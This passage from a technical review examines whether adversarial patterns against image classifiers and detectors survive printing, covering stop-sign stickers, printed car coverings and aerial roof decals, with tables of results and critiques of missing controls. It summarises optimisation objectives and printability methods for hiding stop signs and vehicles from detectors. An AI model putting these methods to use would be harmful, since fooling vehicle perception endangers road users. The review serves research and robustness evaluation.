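*T*(*A*) is the cropped photograph of the printed picture, and *C* is 1 if the classifier labels a picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sums run over all the pictures. The denominator counts the alterations that mislead the classifier on screen, and the numerator counts how many of those no longer mislead it in print. If 50 altered pictures mislead the classifier on screen and it labels 20 of their prints correctly, the destruction rate is 40% and the reappearance rate is 60%.

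Each row of the table covers two sets of 102 pictures, one random and one selected. For the selected set, the researchers chose pictures that the classifier labelled correctly in their original form and confidently mislabelled when altered. The last column gives the share of unaltered prints from the selected set that the classifier mislabelled.

| Method | ε | Destruction rate, random set | Destruction rate, selected set | Unaltered prints mislabelled, selected set |
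|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| Fast | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Fast | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 18.6% |
| Fast | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% | 10.8% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% | 6.1% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
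| Least likely class | 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% | 4.0% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% | 6.1% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% | 7.8% |

The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on screen but the least effective in print. At ε = 16, Inception-v3 correctly labelled 1% of the randomly chosen pictures altered by this method, against 36% of those altered by the fast method. When the pictures were printed and photographed, 72% of the least-likely-class failures disappeared, compared with 12.5% of the fast method's. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative methods, such as the least-likely-class method, rely on fine adjustments between neighbouring pixels, which printing and photographing disturb.

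The unaltered prints matter because printing alone caused some errors. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, the classifier mislabelled 6.9% of the altered prints in the selected set (a destruction rate of 93.1%) and 7.8% of the unaltered ones, so there is no sign that the alteration had any effect in print. For the fast method at ε = 16, the corresponding error rates were 94.9% and 18.2%, so the alteration caused most of the failures among the altered prints.

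Both iterative methods also did worse on the selected set than on the random one, which the researchers had not expected. High confidence in a wrong label on screen did not reliably predict that the error would survive printing. If the same is true of rendered failures, which it could be, printing only the most confident ones would be a bad way to choose which to test.

To find out which part of printing and photographing removed the failures, Kurakin and colleagues applied distortions one at a time to 1,000 altered pictures on screen. Changes in brightness and contrast removed fewer than 5% of the failures from the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression removed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the failures from the iterative methods.

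### Driving towards an altered stop sign

Kurakin and colleagues had straightened every photograph and cropped the pictures to a standard size, which removed most of the effect of viewpoint. When a car approaches a sign, the distance and angle between them change constantly. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether altered signs could fool YOLO under those conditions. YOLO is a detector, which searches a whole scene for objects, draws a box around each one and labels it.

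They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign, and altered each with three methods so that YOLO would detect nothing. For the fast method, they set ε to 51, more than three times the largest value in the earlier experiment. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

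| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | | |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS (a slower optimiser) | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The destruction rates are consistent with counting only signs whose unaltered print YOLO found at the same distance (24 of 28 is 86%). If so, the iterative alteration hid 68% of those signs at half a metre and 14% at a metre and a half. The drop is large, but the figure for the longer distance is based on only 28 signs, because YOLO missed 72 of the 100 unaltered prints there.

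Distance didn't always weaken a pattern. Lu and colleagues altered another 30 signs to mislead a traffic-sign classifier and tested them on YOLO as well. The resulting patterns were coarser. For the fast method, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m, though the second figure appears to cover just nine signs. They concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance.

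Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a "sports ball" for two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would therefore still stop.

However, they had not optimised any alteration for more than one view of the sign, and they acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on irrelevant parts of its output. They showed that single-view patterns tend to fail when filmed from an approaching car, but left open whether someone could design a pattern that works from many views.

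### Stickers optimised over many photographs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed such patterns. Like Athalye and colleagues with EOT, they optimised for the average effect over many views, but they used real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as artificial crops and changes of brightness. Their method looks for the sticker colours δ that minimise

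λ‖*M*δ‖ + *NPS* + E over *i* of [ *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*δ)), *y*\*) ]

The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen areas, which the researchers shaped like graffiti. *T*ᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph *x*ᵢ, *f* is the classifier, and *J* is small when the classifier gives the target label *y*\*. The first term keeps the change small, and *NPS* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

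They tested the results on two small classifiers, one for 17 types of American sign and one for German signs with American stop signs added. They photographed each sign in the laboratory from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° off centre. They counted a success only if the classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

The American classifier classified a full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused the same error from all 15 positions in one design and from 10 in another. Stickers made for the German classifier worked from 12. The researchers then filmed from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The poster worked in 100% of these frames, and the stickers worked in 84.8% on the American classifier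 and 87.5% on the German one. The American classifier identified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

This control rules out distance, angle and the camera as causes. Eykholt and colleagues describe no test with unoptimised stickers, so any stickers of that size might confuse the classifier. As with the missing control prints for TT3D, this gap is minor because a success required one particular wrong label.

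The method also caused Inception-v3 to misclassify household objects. The model classified a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs and as a "pitcher" in the other 4. It classified a microwave as a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs.

### From classifiers to detectors

These results answered the objection about distance and angle, at least for classifiers. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, replied that nobody needs a classifier that only works on cropped signs. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, saying the effect was too strong to need significance tests.

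They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of slant and distance, as the QR codes had done for the printed photographs. A detector has to place its own box, often inaccurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and with some background around it. The two sign classifiers also worked on crops of only 32 by 32 pixels, which an attacker may find easier to control.

Data from Eykholt and colleagues address part of this objection, showing that inaccurate cropping weakened their sticker attack but did not stop it. They had cropped their photographs by hand, and they later repeated the test with partly random crops. With these crops, the American classifier assigned the target label in 70% of cases and some wrong label in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

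The reply was also a transfer test, because the stickers had been optimised against the two small classifiers, not against YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then optimised a poster and a pair of stickers directly against YOLO v2. Their method lowered the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of the detector's boxes while moving and rotating the sign at random within the scene. They began filming 30 feet from the sign and stopped when it left the picture. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

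| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Under the majority-vote standard that Lu and colleagues proposed, YOLO v2 would have missed the sign in all four videos, and Faster R-CNN would have found it in both outdoor videos.

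The main weakness is that Eykholt and colleagues report no miss rate for an unaltered sign in the same conditions. In the classifier tests, success meant one specific wrong label, but here it means the detector missed the sign, which also happens with unaltered signs. YOLO had missed 35% of the unaltered A4 prints at half a metre. A full-size sign within 30 feet is probably much easier to detect, so the attack very likely explains most of the misses, but the exact share is unknown.

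The test answered the objection that no physical pattern could fool a detector, but only for one detector at short range. It did not show whether the pattern would work from a moving car or against a complete driving system. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) notes, the detectors' training dataset has a class for stop signs but none for other traffic signs, so the experiment could not show a detector mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

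### The non-printability score

The *NPS* term in the sticker formula comes from the attack on face recognition with printed spectacle frames. To keep the pattern within the printer's gamut, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, gave each colour *c* in it a non-printability score:

*NPS*(*c*) = ∏ over *p* in *P* of |*c* − *p*|

The score of a colour *c* is the product of its distances to each colour in *P*, a set of printable colours, so it is zero if *c* is in *P*. A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. To obtain *P*, the researchers printed a palette of evenly spaced colours, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours they recorded to 30 representative ones.

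Because the score multiplies a colour's distances from all the printable colours, a colour that is farther from anything the printer can make sometimes gets a better (lower) score. Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, with brightness 0.3 and 0.8. A grey of 0.18 is 0.12 from the first and 0.62 from the second, so it scores 0.12 × 0.62 = 0.074. A grey of 0.55 is 0.25 from both, so it scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063, although it is about twice as far from the nearest printable grey. The score is useful for steering an optimiser away from extreme colours, but it doesn't measure how large the printing error will be.

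The non-printability score does not measure whether the printer produces the colour specified in the file. A printable colour can still come out wrong because the printer needs a different input to produce it. Sharif and colleagues handled this separately, with their fixed map from intended to actual colours. The score also does not account for blur, paper gloss, or any lighting or camera other than those used to photograph the palette.

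In a print-and-scan test, the average error was 22.9 per pixel. An alteration spread over the whole face had needed an average change of only 1.7 to work on screen, so the researchers considered it impractical to print. But an alteration can survive an error larger than itself. The fast method's patterns mostly survived printing at ε = 16, perhaps because much of a printer's error is a general shift in brightness or contrast, which had done little damage in the tests on screen.

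The spectacle frames show that a printable pattern can still fail when photographed. The researchers made six pairs, each meant to make one of three wearers pass for a particular other person, and used the same printability score, colour correction and printer for all six. Four pairs worked in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in only 16%. The researchers took all the photographs from the same distance in a room without outside windows, so the choice of wearer, target person and network mattered more than differences in viewing conditions.

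### Why two recent studies disagree

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that printing removed most of the effect of adversarial patches, which are small patterned squares on or near an object. They made patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using one attack on the detector YOLOv3 and another on Faster R-CNN. The detectors' mean confidence was 0.97 for the bare objects, 0.66 with the patches pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the patches printed. The printed patches therefore lowered mean confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones.

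Calculating a failure rate from confidence scores requires a detection threshold. If a detector reports every object above a confidence of 0.5, the digital patches were not very strong, since only two of the ten hid their object, both on YOLOv3. The cup's confidence was 0.24 on screen and 0.58 in print, and the plant's was 0.25 and 0.87, so neither failure would have reappeared in print. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such failures reappear.

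Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate colours and camera noise. They report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, even with an industrial printer, but this includes differences of any size. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels. The largest single difference, which is more informative, averaged 221 between digital and printed patches and 75 between the repeated photographs.

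They then optimised patches with a projector instead of a printer. The projector threw a pattern onto the object, a camera photographed it, and software adjusted the pattern and projected it again. A patch optimised this way against YOLOv3 lowered the stop sign's confidence to 0 and the car's to 0.16, while printed patches left them at 1.00 and 0.96. This supports the idea that the attack fails in print because printed patches are optimised without feedback from the camera. But the projector also changed the picture much more than the stickers did, and the researchers report no control with a plain or random projection, so some of the effect may be glare.

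The projector results also show that a patch optimised through the camera can be more effective than a digital one. In a test with repeated runs, the digital patch lowered YOLOv3's confidence in the stop sign by 12%, and the projected one lowered it by 100%. This contradicts the common assumption that a model's accuracy under digital attack is a lower limit on its accuracy under physical attack. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) makes that assumption because making a real sticker introduces errors, which is reasonable when the sticker is a print of the same pattern.

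Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report the opposite result for printing. They say that their method, AdvAD, keeps a high success rate both when they print a picture containing the patch and when they place a printed patch in real indoor and outdoor scenes. They support this with example photographs, but give no success rate, number of photographs or camera distance for either physical test.

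Their digital tests are more thorough. They score detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both correct labels and accurate boxes. On a standard collection of photographs, the average over three detectors was 28 with the AdvAD patch, 50 with a plain white patch, 54 with a grey one and 56 with random noise. The white patch shows how much merely covering part of an object lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues did not report the same comparison for printed patches.

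The two studies optimised their patches differently. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of published attacks and aimed each patch at one detector. Zhu and colleagues optimised against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, varied the size, rotation and colour of the training pictures, blanked out random parts of the patch, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Smoother patterns should lose less to blur, and the least-likely-class results suggest that patterns tuned finely to one classifier stop working first. The difference in optimisation is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Biton and colleagues also printed patches from NAP, an attack intended for physical use, and Faster R-CNN still recognised the car with a confidence of 0.98 and the cup with 1.00.

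Size and distance may matter as much. In the tests for which Biton and colleagues give dimensions, the patch was 4.5 cm square, or about 6% of the 33 cm model car's length times its height. They photographed the first set of printed patches from 0.5 m. At that distance even the projected patches lowered YOLOv3's confidence in the car by a median of only 0.65%, compared with 77% at 1.5 m. The short distance can't fully explain why the printed patches failed, since they also failed on the car and the stop sign at 1.5 m. Zhu and colleagues scaled each patch to the object but do not state the proportion, so their printed patches may have covered much more of the object.

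Papers could also disagree because they report different things, even if there is no real difference between their patches. Biton and colleagues averaged over every object they tested, while example photographs can show an attack at its best. A patch that hides a van in one photograph out of five would look like a failure in the average, but a success if only that photograph were shown.

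## Printed coverings and decals on vehicles

A pattern that covers a car bends round the bodywork, and a camera may see it from any side. Researchers therefore usually optimise the pattern on a rendered car, then print it and fix it to a scale model. Most of these attacks target detectors, usually to make them miss the car.

### A model car on a turntable

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, used two renderers because neither kind was enough alone. A physically based renderer imitates the way light reflects from paint and glass, which makes its pictures realistic, but an optimiser can't use it to calculate how a change in the texture would alter the picture. A differentiable renderer allows that calculation but simplifies the lighting. The researchers drew the street and the bare parts of the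 car with CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and drew the covered panels with the differentiable renderer PyTorch3D. They then joined the two pictures:

*I* = *D* · *P* + *C* · (1 − *P*)

*C* is the CARLA image, and *D* is the differentiably rendered one after random changes in brightness and contrast, as in EOT. The mask *P* is 1 where the covering is visible and 0 elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues also rearranged the texture map in a modelling program until it wrapped round the car with little distortion, then printed it as flat pieces. Without this correction, the wrapping would stretch some areas and squeeze others, so a flat print would not match the render once stuck to the car.

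For the physical test, they stuck the pieces to a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala on a rotating platform. A fixed phone filmed the car at 30 frames per second, once from level with it and once from 20° above. Each turn took about 28 seconds, giving roughly 840 frames. They compared their own design, PAV-Camou, with a more natural-looking version of it, coverings made with five published methods (DAS, FCA, TPA, UPC and CAC), and a covering of random coloured squares. They optimised both PAV-Camou coverings against Faster R-CNN.

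Each table cell gives the success rate on renders, then the share of physical frames in which the detector missed the car, both as percentages. Liu and colleagues report how often the detector found the car, so the second number is 100 minus their figure.

| Covering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR | DINO | DDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 18 | – / 38 | – / 16 | – / 19 | – / 42 | – / 22 |
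| Random squares | 28 / 18 | 29 / 56 | 22 / 5 | 40 / 31 | 47 / 55 | 40 / 30 |
| DAS | 28 / 23 | 40 / 49 | 38 / 13 | 30 / 42 | 70 / 72 | 65 / 40 |
| FCA | 41 / 32 | 37 / 72 | 32 / 13 | 65 / 45 | 87 / 94 | 68 / 31 |
| TPA | 31 / 26 | 48 / 66 | 45 / 15 | 28 / 53 | 57 / 55 | 46 / 35 |
| UPC | 43 / 30 | 46 / 33 | 42 / 19 | 46 / 50 | 88 / 58 | 66 / 14 |
| CAC | 54 / 39 | 53 / 95 | 45 / 15 | 65 / 66 | 91 / 68 | 69 / 60 |
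| PAV-Camou, natural | 77 / 35 | 87 / 72 | 85 / 16 | 76 / 45 | 97 / 55 | 87 / 47 |
| PAV-Camou | 90 / 91 | 83 / 99 | 87 / 30 | 84 / 80 | 99 / 88 | 98 / 85 |

The rendered and physical rates in a cell don't measure quite the same thing. Liu and colleagues leave the rendered rate blank for the bare car, which suggests that it includes only pictures in which the detector had found the bare car. The physical rate includes every miss, even those that would have happened without a covering, and the detectors missed the bare model in 16% to 42% of frames.

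A rough correction is to calculate the share of a detector's physical detections that the covering removed. Faster R-CNN found the bare car in 81.8% of frames and the PAV-Camou car in 9.1%, so the covering removed 89% of its detections, almost exactly the rendered rate. The same calculation gives 98% for YOLOv3, 81% for DDQ, 78% for DINO and 75% for DETR. For SSD it gives only 16%, against a rendered rate of 87%. The covering remained effective after printing against five detectors but lost most of its effect against SSD, and the rendered results would not have predicted that SSD would be the exception.

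The other coverings did much worse. DDQ detected the UPC car more often than the bare one (86% of frames against 78%), although UPC had succeeded on 66% of renders. Part of this loss may come from how the researchers printed the rival designs. Several of those methods colour each small face of the 3D model separately and provide no flat map, so the researchers printed rendered pictures of the car and cut the panels out of them.

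To test what the realistic renderer contributed, Liu and colleagues also printed a covering optimised with the differentiable renderer alone. Faster R-CNN detected the car with this covering in 50% of frames, compared with 9% for the full method. YOLOv3 detected it in 78%, compared with 1% for the full method, and did so more often than it detected the bare car. A covering made with both renderers but without the corrected wrapping did about as badly. This is some of the most direct evidence that better graphics during optimisation help rendered failures persist after printing, though it comes from one print of each design on one model car.

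The physical results also rest on less evidence than 840 frames per turn. All the figures are multiples of 1/88, so each was probably calculated from 88 sampled frames.

### One score in the simulator and on the model

Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, solved the same problem with a neural network instead of a second renderer. They rendered cars in many plain colours in CARLA and trained the network to predict how a given picture would look if the car were a different colour. The network learned to reproduce shadows and reflections. Because gradients can be computed through the network, they could use it to optimise a small pattern that repeats over the whole car.

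For the physical test, they 3D-printed two 1:10 models of a Tesla Model 3, one plain and one with a pattern they had optimised against the detector EfficientDet-D0. They photographed each model every 45° in ten places, indoors and outdoors, for a total of 80 photographs per car. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they scored renders and photographs with the same measure, average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

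| Detector | Car's surface | Renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | Plain | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | Random pattern | 0.62 | no such model |
| EfficientDet-D0 | Optimised pattern | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| YOLOv4 | Plain | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| YOLOv4 | Random pattern | 0.89 | no such model |
| YOLOv4 | Optimised pattern | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Some of the agreement between the two scores of 0.34 is probably luck rather than transfer. The rendered car was a Toyota Camry, and the renders covered three distances and three camera heights, while the photographs kept both roughly constant. The printed pattern harmed YOLOv4's detection more than the rendered one did, even though the printed pattern targeted EfficientDet-D0 and the rendered one appears to have been optimised against YOLOv4. Printing can hardly have improved the pattern, so the photographed views were probably easier for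 the attacker.

The missing random-pattern model is a bigger problem. In the simulator, a random pattern reduced EfficientDet-D0's performance by 0.36, more than half of the 0.64 reduction from the optimised pattern. The same may be true of the photographs. Suryanto and colleagues show that a car with this covering is hard to detect, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the optimisation.

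### Real cars seen from above

Scale models avoid the cost of covering a real car. Covering only the part that a drone or satellite sees also saves effort. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the roofs of real cars, and strips 3.2 metres long to lie on the ground around them. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres up) and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then pasted patches into the photographs at about the size the prints would have, without using a 3D renderer, and optimised the patches against YOLOv3.

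They then put the printed patches on or around three cars and filmed the same two places. They measured the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. The table shows how much each patch lowered this score.

| Place and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
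| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 79% (blue car), 49% (grey car), 25% (white car) |

Du and colleagues conclude that the threat is realistic. The roof patches tested in the side street support this conclusion, because the printed versions worked about as well as the digital one and far better than a random pattern had worked digitally. The other results are weaker evidence. The researchers report no physical test of a random pattern, and in the digital car park test a random pattern lowered the score by 51%, more than the printed patch did on the grey or the white car. The strips around the white car worked barely better than the digital random pattern (25% against 22%).

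The car park figures also don't separate the effect of the car from that of the light, since the blue car stood in the shade and the other two in the sun. A 25% fall may still leave the car detected, since it would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.68, above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used for the original photographs.

The physical results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) come from the same experiment, since the table cites Du and colleagues and repeats all eleven of their figures. Woo and Lee add a new set of digital tests, in which the strips again lowered objectness more than the roof patch did. They conclude that patches transfer to real scenes, but that the best placement changes from the ground in digital tests to the roof in real scenes. They suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car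 and stays in view, whereas small errors in laying out the strips change the pattern's position relative to the car.

The new tests also show that most of the drop in the detector's performance doesn't depend on optimising the pattern. Its mean average precision was 56 out of 100 without a patch, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the optimised one.

### A patch that was the wrong size

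*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result to Du and colleagues. The researchers fixed patches 4 feet square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep through the Californian desert and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

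The patches were meant to fill the picture with false detections and draw the detector away from real objects. On screen, the larger patch cut the mean average precision of a detector trained on aerial photographs of cars from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 0.27. When the researchers photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, false detections still appeared, so printing had not destroyed the pattern.

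The most likely explanation is the print's size. One of the digital patches was 160 pixels wide on satellite images with 0.3 metres per pixel, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The print was about 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. Hartnett and colleagues found in a digital example that shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size completely removed its effect.

They also left out EOT, the usual protection against such changes, for all but one patch. Varying that patch's scale between half and double made no noticeable difference, but a factor of 40 is far outside that range. Du and colleagues had matched the digital patch to the size of the print and optimised it on pictures of the place where they later used it. The two results are compatible, because a patch can work from the air if the attacker knows roughly how large it will appear, and the attack that failed lacked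 that preparation.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude more broadly that such patches pose no immediate threat to safety-critical systems. They add that other physical attacks might work, and that they judged some of their results by looking at example frames instead of calculating rates. The failure is also weak evidence about well-trained detectors, since the one trained on satellite pictures scored only 0.05 before any attack.

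### Optimising with the colours a printer can make

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) returned to rendered vehicles and took more care over the printing. They designed a 2-metre-square decal for the roof or cargo bed of a vehicle seen from almost straight above.

They first measured their printer's gamut by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it, and comparing each printed colour with the one requested. The median error was 14.4 CIEDE2000 units, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Mean chroma (distance from grey) fell from 60.1 to 32.7.

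They then made two decals with the same settings but different available colours. One could use evenly spaced colours from the whole digital range, and the other could use only colours from the scanned chart. Restricting a decal to the chart's colours is stricter than using the non-printability score of Sharif and colleagues, which only discourages unprintable colours.

Shrestha and colleagues rendered the decals on three vehicles that they had not used in the optimisation, in 2,534 pictures. They tested four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as vehicle, road and so on. They counted a success only if the model had located the vehicle without a decal and failed to locate it with one. They also rendered the same vehicles with an ordinary cargo marking of equal size, as a control, and defined

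net success = success rate of the optimised decal − success rate of the control

The table gives the raw rates in per cent, averaged over three optimisation runs for each set of colours. The last column shows whether every run with one set of colours beat every run with the other. CLIPSeg is a segmentation model that takes a written description of what to look for, and the table lists two descriptions.

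| Model | Control | Full digital range | Printable colours | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3 | 65.5 | 77.5 | printable |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | none |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.7 | printable |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | none |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | none |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | printable |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 | full range |
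| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0 | 53.6 | 41.4 | full range |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | none |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | full range, barely |
| FCOS (detector) | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | full range |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 | full range |

Restricting the decal to printable colours raised net success on three segmentation models and lowered it on CLIPSeg and at least two detectors. The gains are surprising, because the restriction only reduces the optimiser's options. But all of these rates come from renders, which show unprintable colours too. The decal with the full digital range would change colour in print, and the comparison doesn't measure how it would then perform.

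The particular hues in a palette seem to matter, for reasons nobody has yet explained. Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more palettes on SegFormer-B0 to see whether the gains came from using duller or fewer colours, which might steer the optimiser away from fragile detail. Raising the chroma to the level of the full digital range made almost no difference, and changing the number of colours had no consistent effect. But three palettes with the same number of colours, similar lightness and chroma, and randomly chosen hues succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time. They ran the optimisation only once for each palette, so small differences between palettes mean little.

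The other requirements of a realistic decal can reduce its success much more than the choice of palette does. With a smaller decal, 1.2 metres across, success on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1% when the researchers removed detail too fine for the camera, limited the colours and kept the design close to a cargo marking. A decal is also less effective when it has to work on every vehicle. In 24 test pictures, a printable decal optimised for each picture hid the vehicle every time, while the general-purpose decal hid it in 42%.

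### How much of the effect is just a decal

RetinaNet lost 3.4% of the vehicles it had found when they carried an ordinary cargo marking as a control, and just over 5% when they carried the optimised decals. Most of the decals' apparent success therefore came from having something on the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues say the control accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw success against detectors. Their figures support this for three of the four detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share is only a little over a third.

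The control hardly matters for most of the segmentation models, because the cargo marking almost never caused them to miss a vehicle. DeepLabv3-R101 is an exception. Its high rates also call for caution because it located only 27% of the vehicles without a decal, so its 77.5% applies to about a quarter of the pictures.

Du et al. and Suryanto et al. both included a random pattern in their digital tests but not in their physical tests, where it would have been more informative. Of the vehicle tests described here, only the turntable experiment included photographs of a covering without an optimised design.

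### Twenty-four pairs of photographs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. Under three kinds of lighting, they took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal, from the same position and seconds apart. They then ran RetinaNet on the photographs.

They had planned to work out the camera's position from a printed frame of markers in the scene, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly. Its width came out at 0.55 of its height, when the two should have been equal. The ratio was the same at every distance, which pointed to the frame and not the camera. They used the vehicle's known length instead:

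distance = focal length in pixels × real length / length in pixels

If a model 10 centimetres long covers 300 pixels, and the focal length is 3,000 pixels, the camera is 3,000 × 10 / 300 = 100 centimetres away. For a 1:40 model, this distance corresponds to an altitude of 40 metres. The method needs no markers, so other testers could use it as a check even when their markers work.

By this calculation, 21 of the 24 pairs fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs, with and without the decal. From the decal's zero successes in 21 attempts, the researchers put the upper limit on its true success rate at 13.3%, with 95% confidence. They report a simulated rate of 12.1% for similar views, so the test can't rule out that the printed decal works as well as the rendered one.

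The comparison may be even less informative than that, because the 12.1% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that all four detectors stayed between 0% and 11% at every viewing angle. RetinaNet's rate over all the renders was about 5%. At that rate, 21 photographs would produce about one success on average, so getting none is unsurprising even if printing did not weaken the decal.

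The only success came from one of the three excluded pairs, all taken from so close that they corresponded to an altitude below the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues excluded the pair for that reason, not because of its outcome. RetinaNet found the vehicle without the decal in two of the three pairs, and in one of those the decal lowered its score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the threshold of 0.5. This fits a pattern in their renders, where the decal hid vehicles from SegFormer-B0 in 69% of near-overhead pictures from below 30 metres and in under 4% from above 50. But they describe no photographs with the ordinary cargo marking, so any marking might have had the same effect on a score that was already low.

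Shrestha and colleagues say their result agrees in direction with those of Hartnett and colleagues and of Woo and Lee, who they say found a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness. The comparison with Woo and Lee doesn't hold, because the physical figures in Woo and Lee come from Du and colleagues, whose roof patches worked. That leaves one test in which patches transferred at least partly, one in which they failed at the wrong scale, and one too small to show whether they transfer.

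The decal's strongest simulated effects were on segmentation models, but these effects could not be tested with the photographs because, even without a decal, the segmentation model located the die-cast vehicle accurately enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs, compared with 1,800 of the 2,534 renders. The die-cast models may have filled too much of the picture, or their paint and proportions may have looked wrong. Shrestha and colleagues did not check the undecorated vehicle before the photography session, and they advise anyone who repeats the test to do so.

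## Rendered scenes rebuilt with real objects

Patches, coverings and decals all change the object they are applied to. Checking a failure found in rendered images, such as the tilted mug, needs no printing, but the render has to match a specific object and room, and someone has to position the object by hand.

### The 3DB studio

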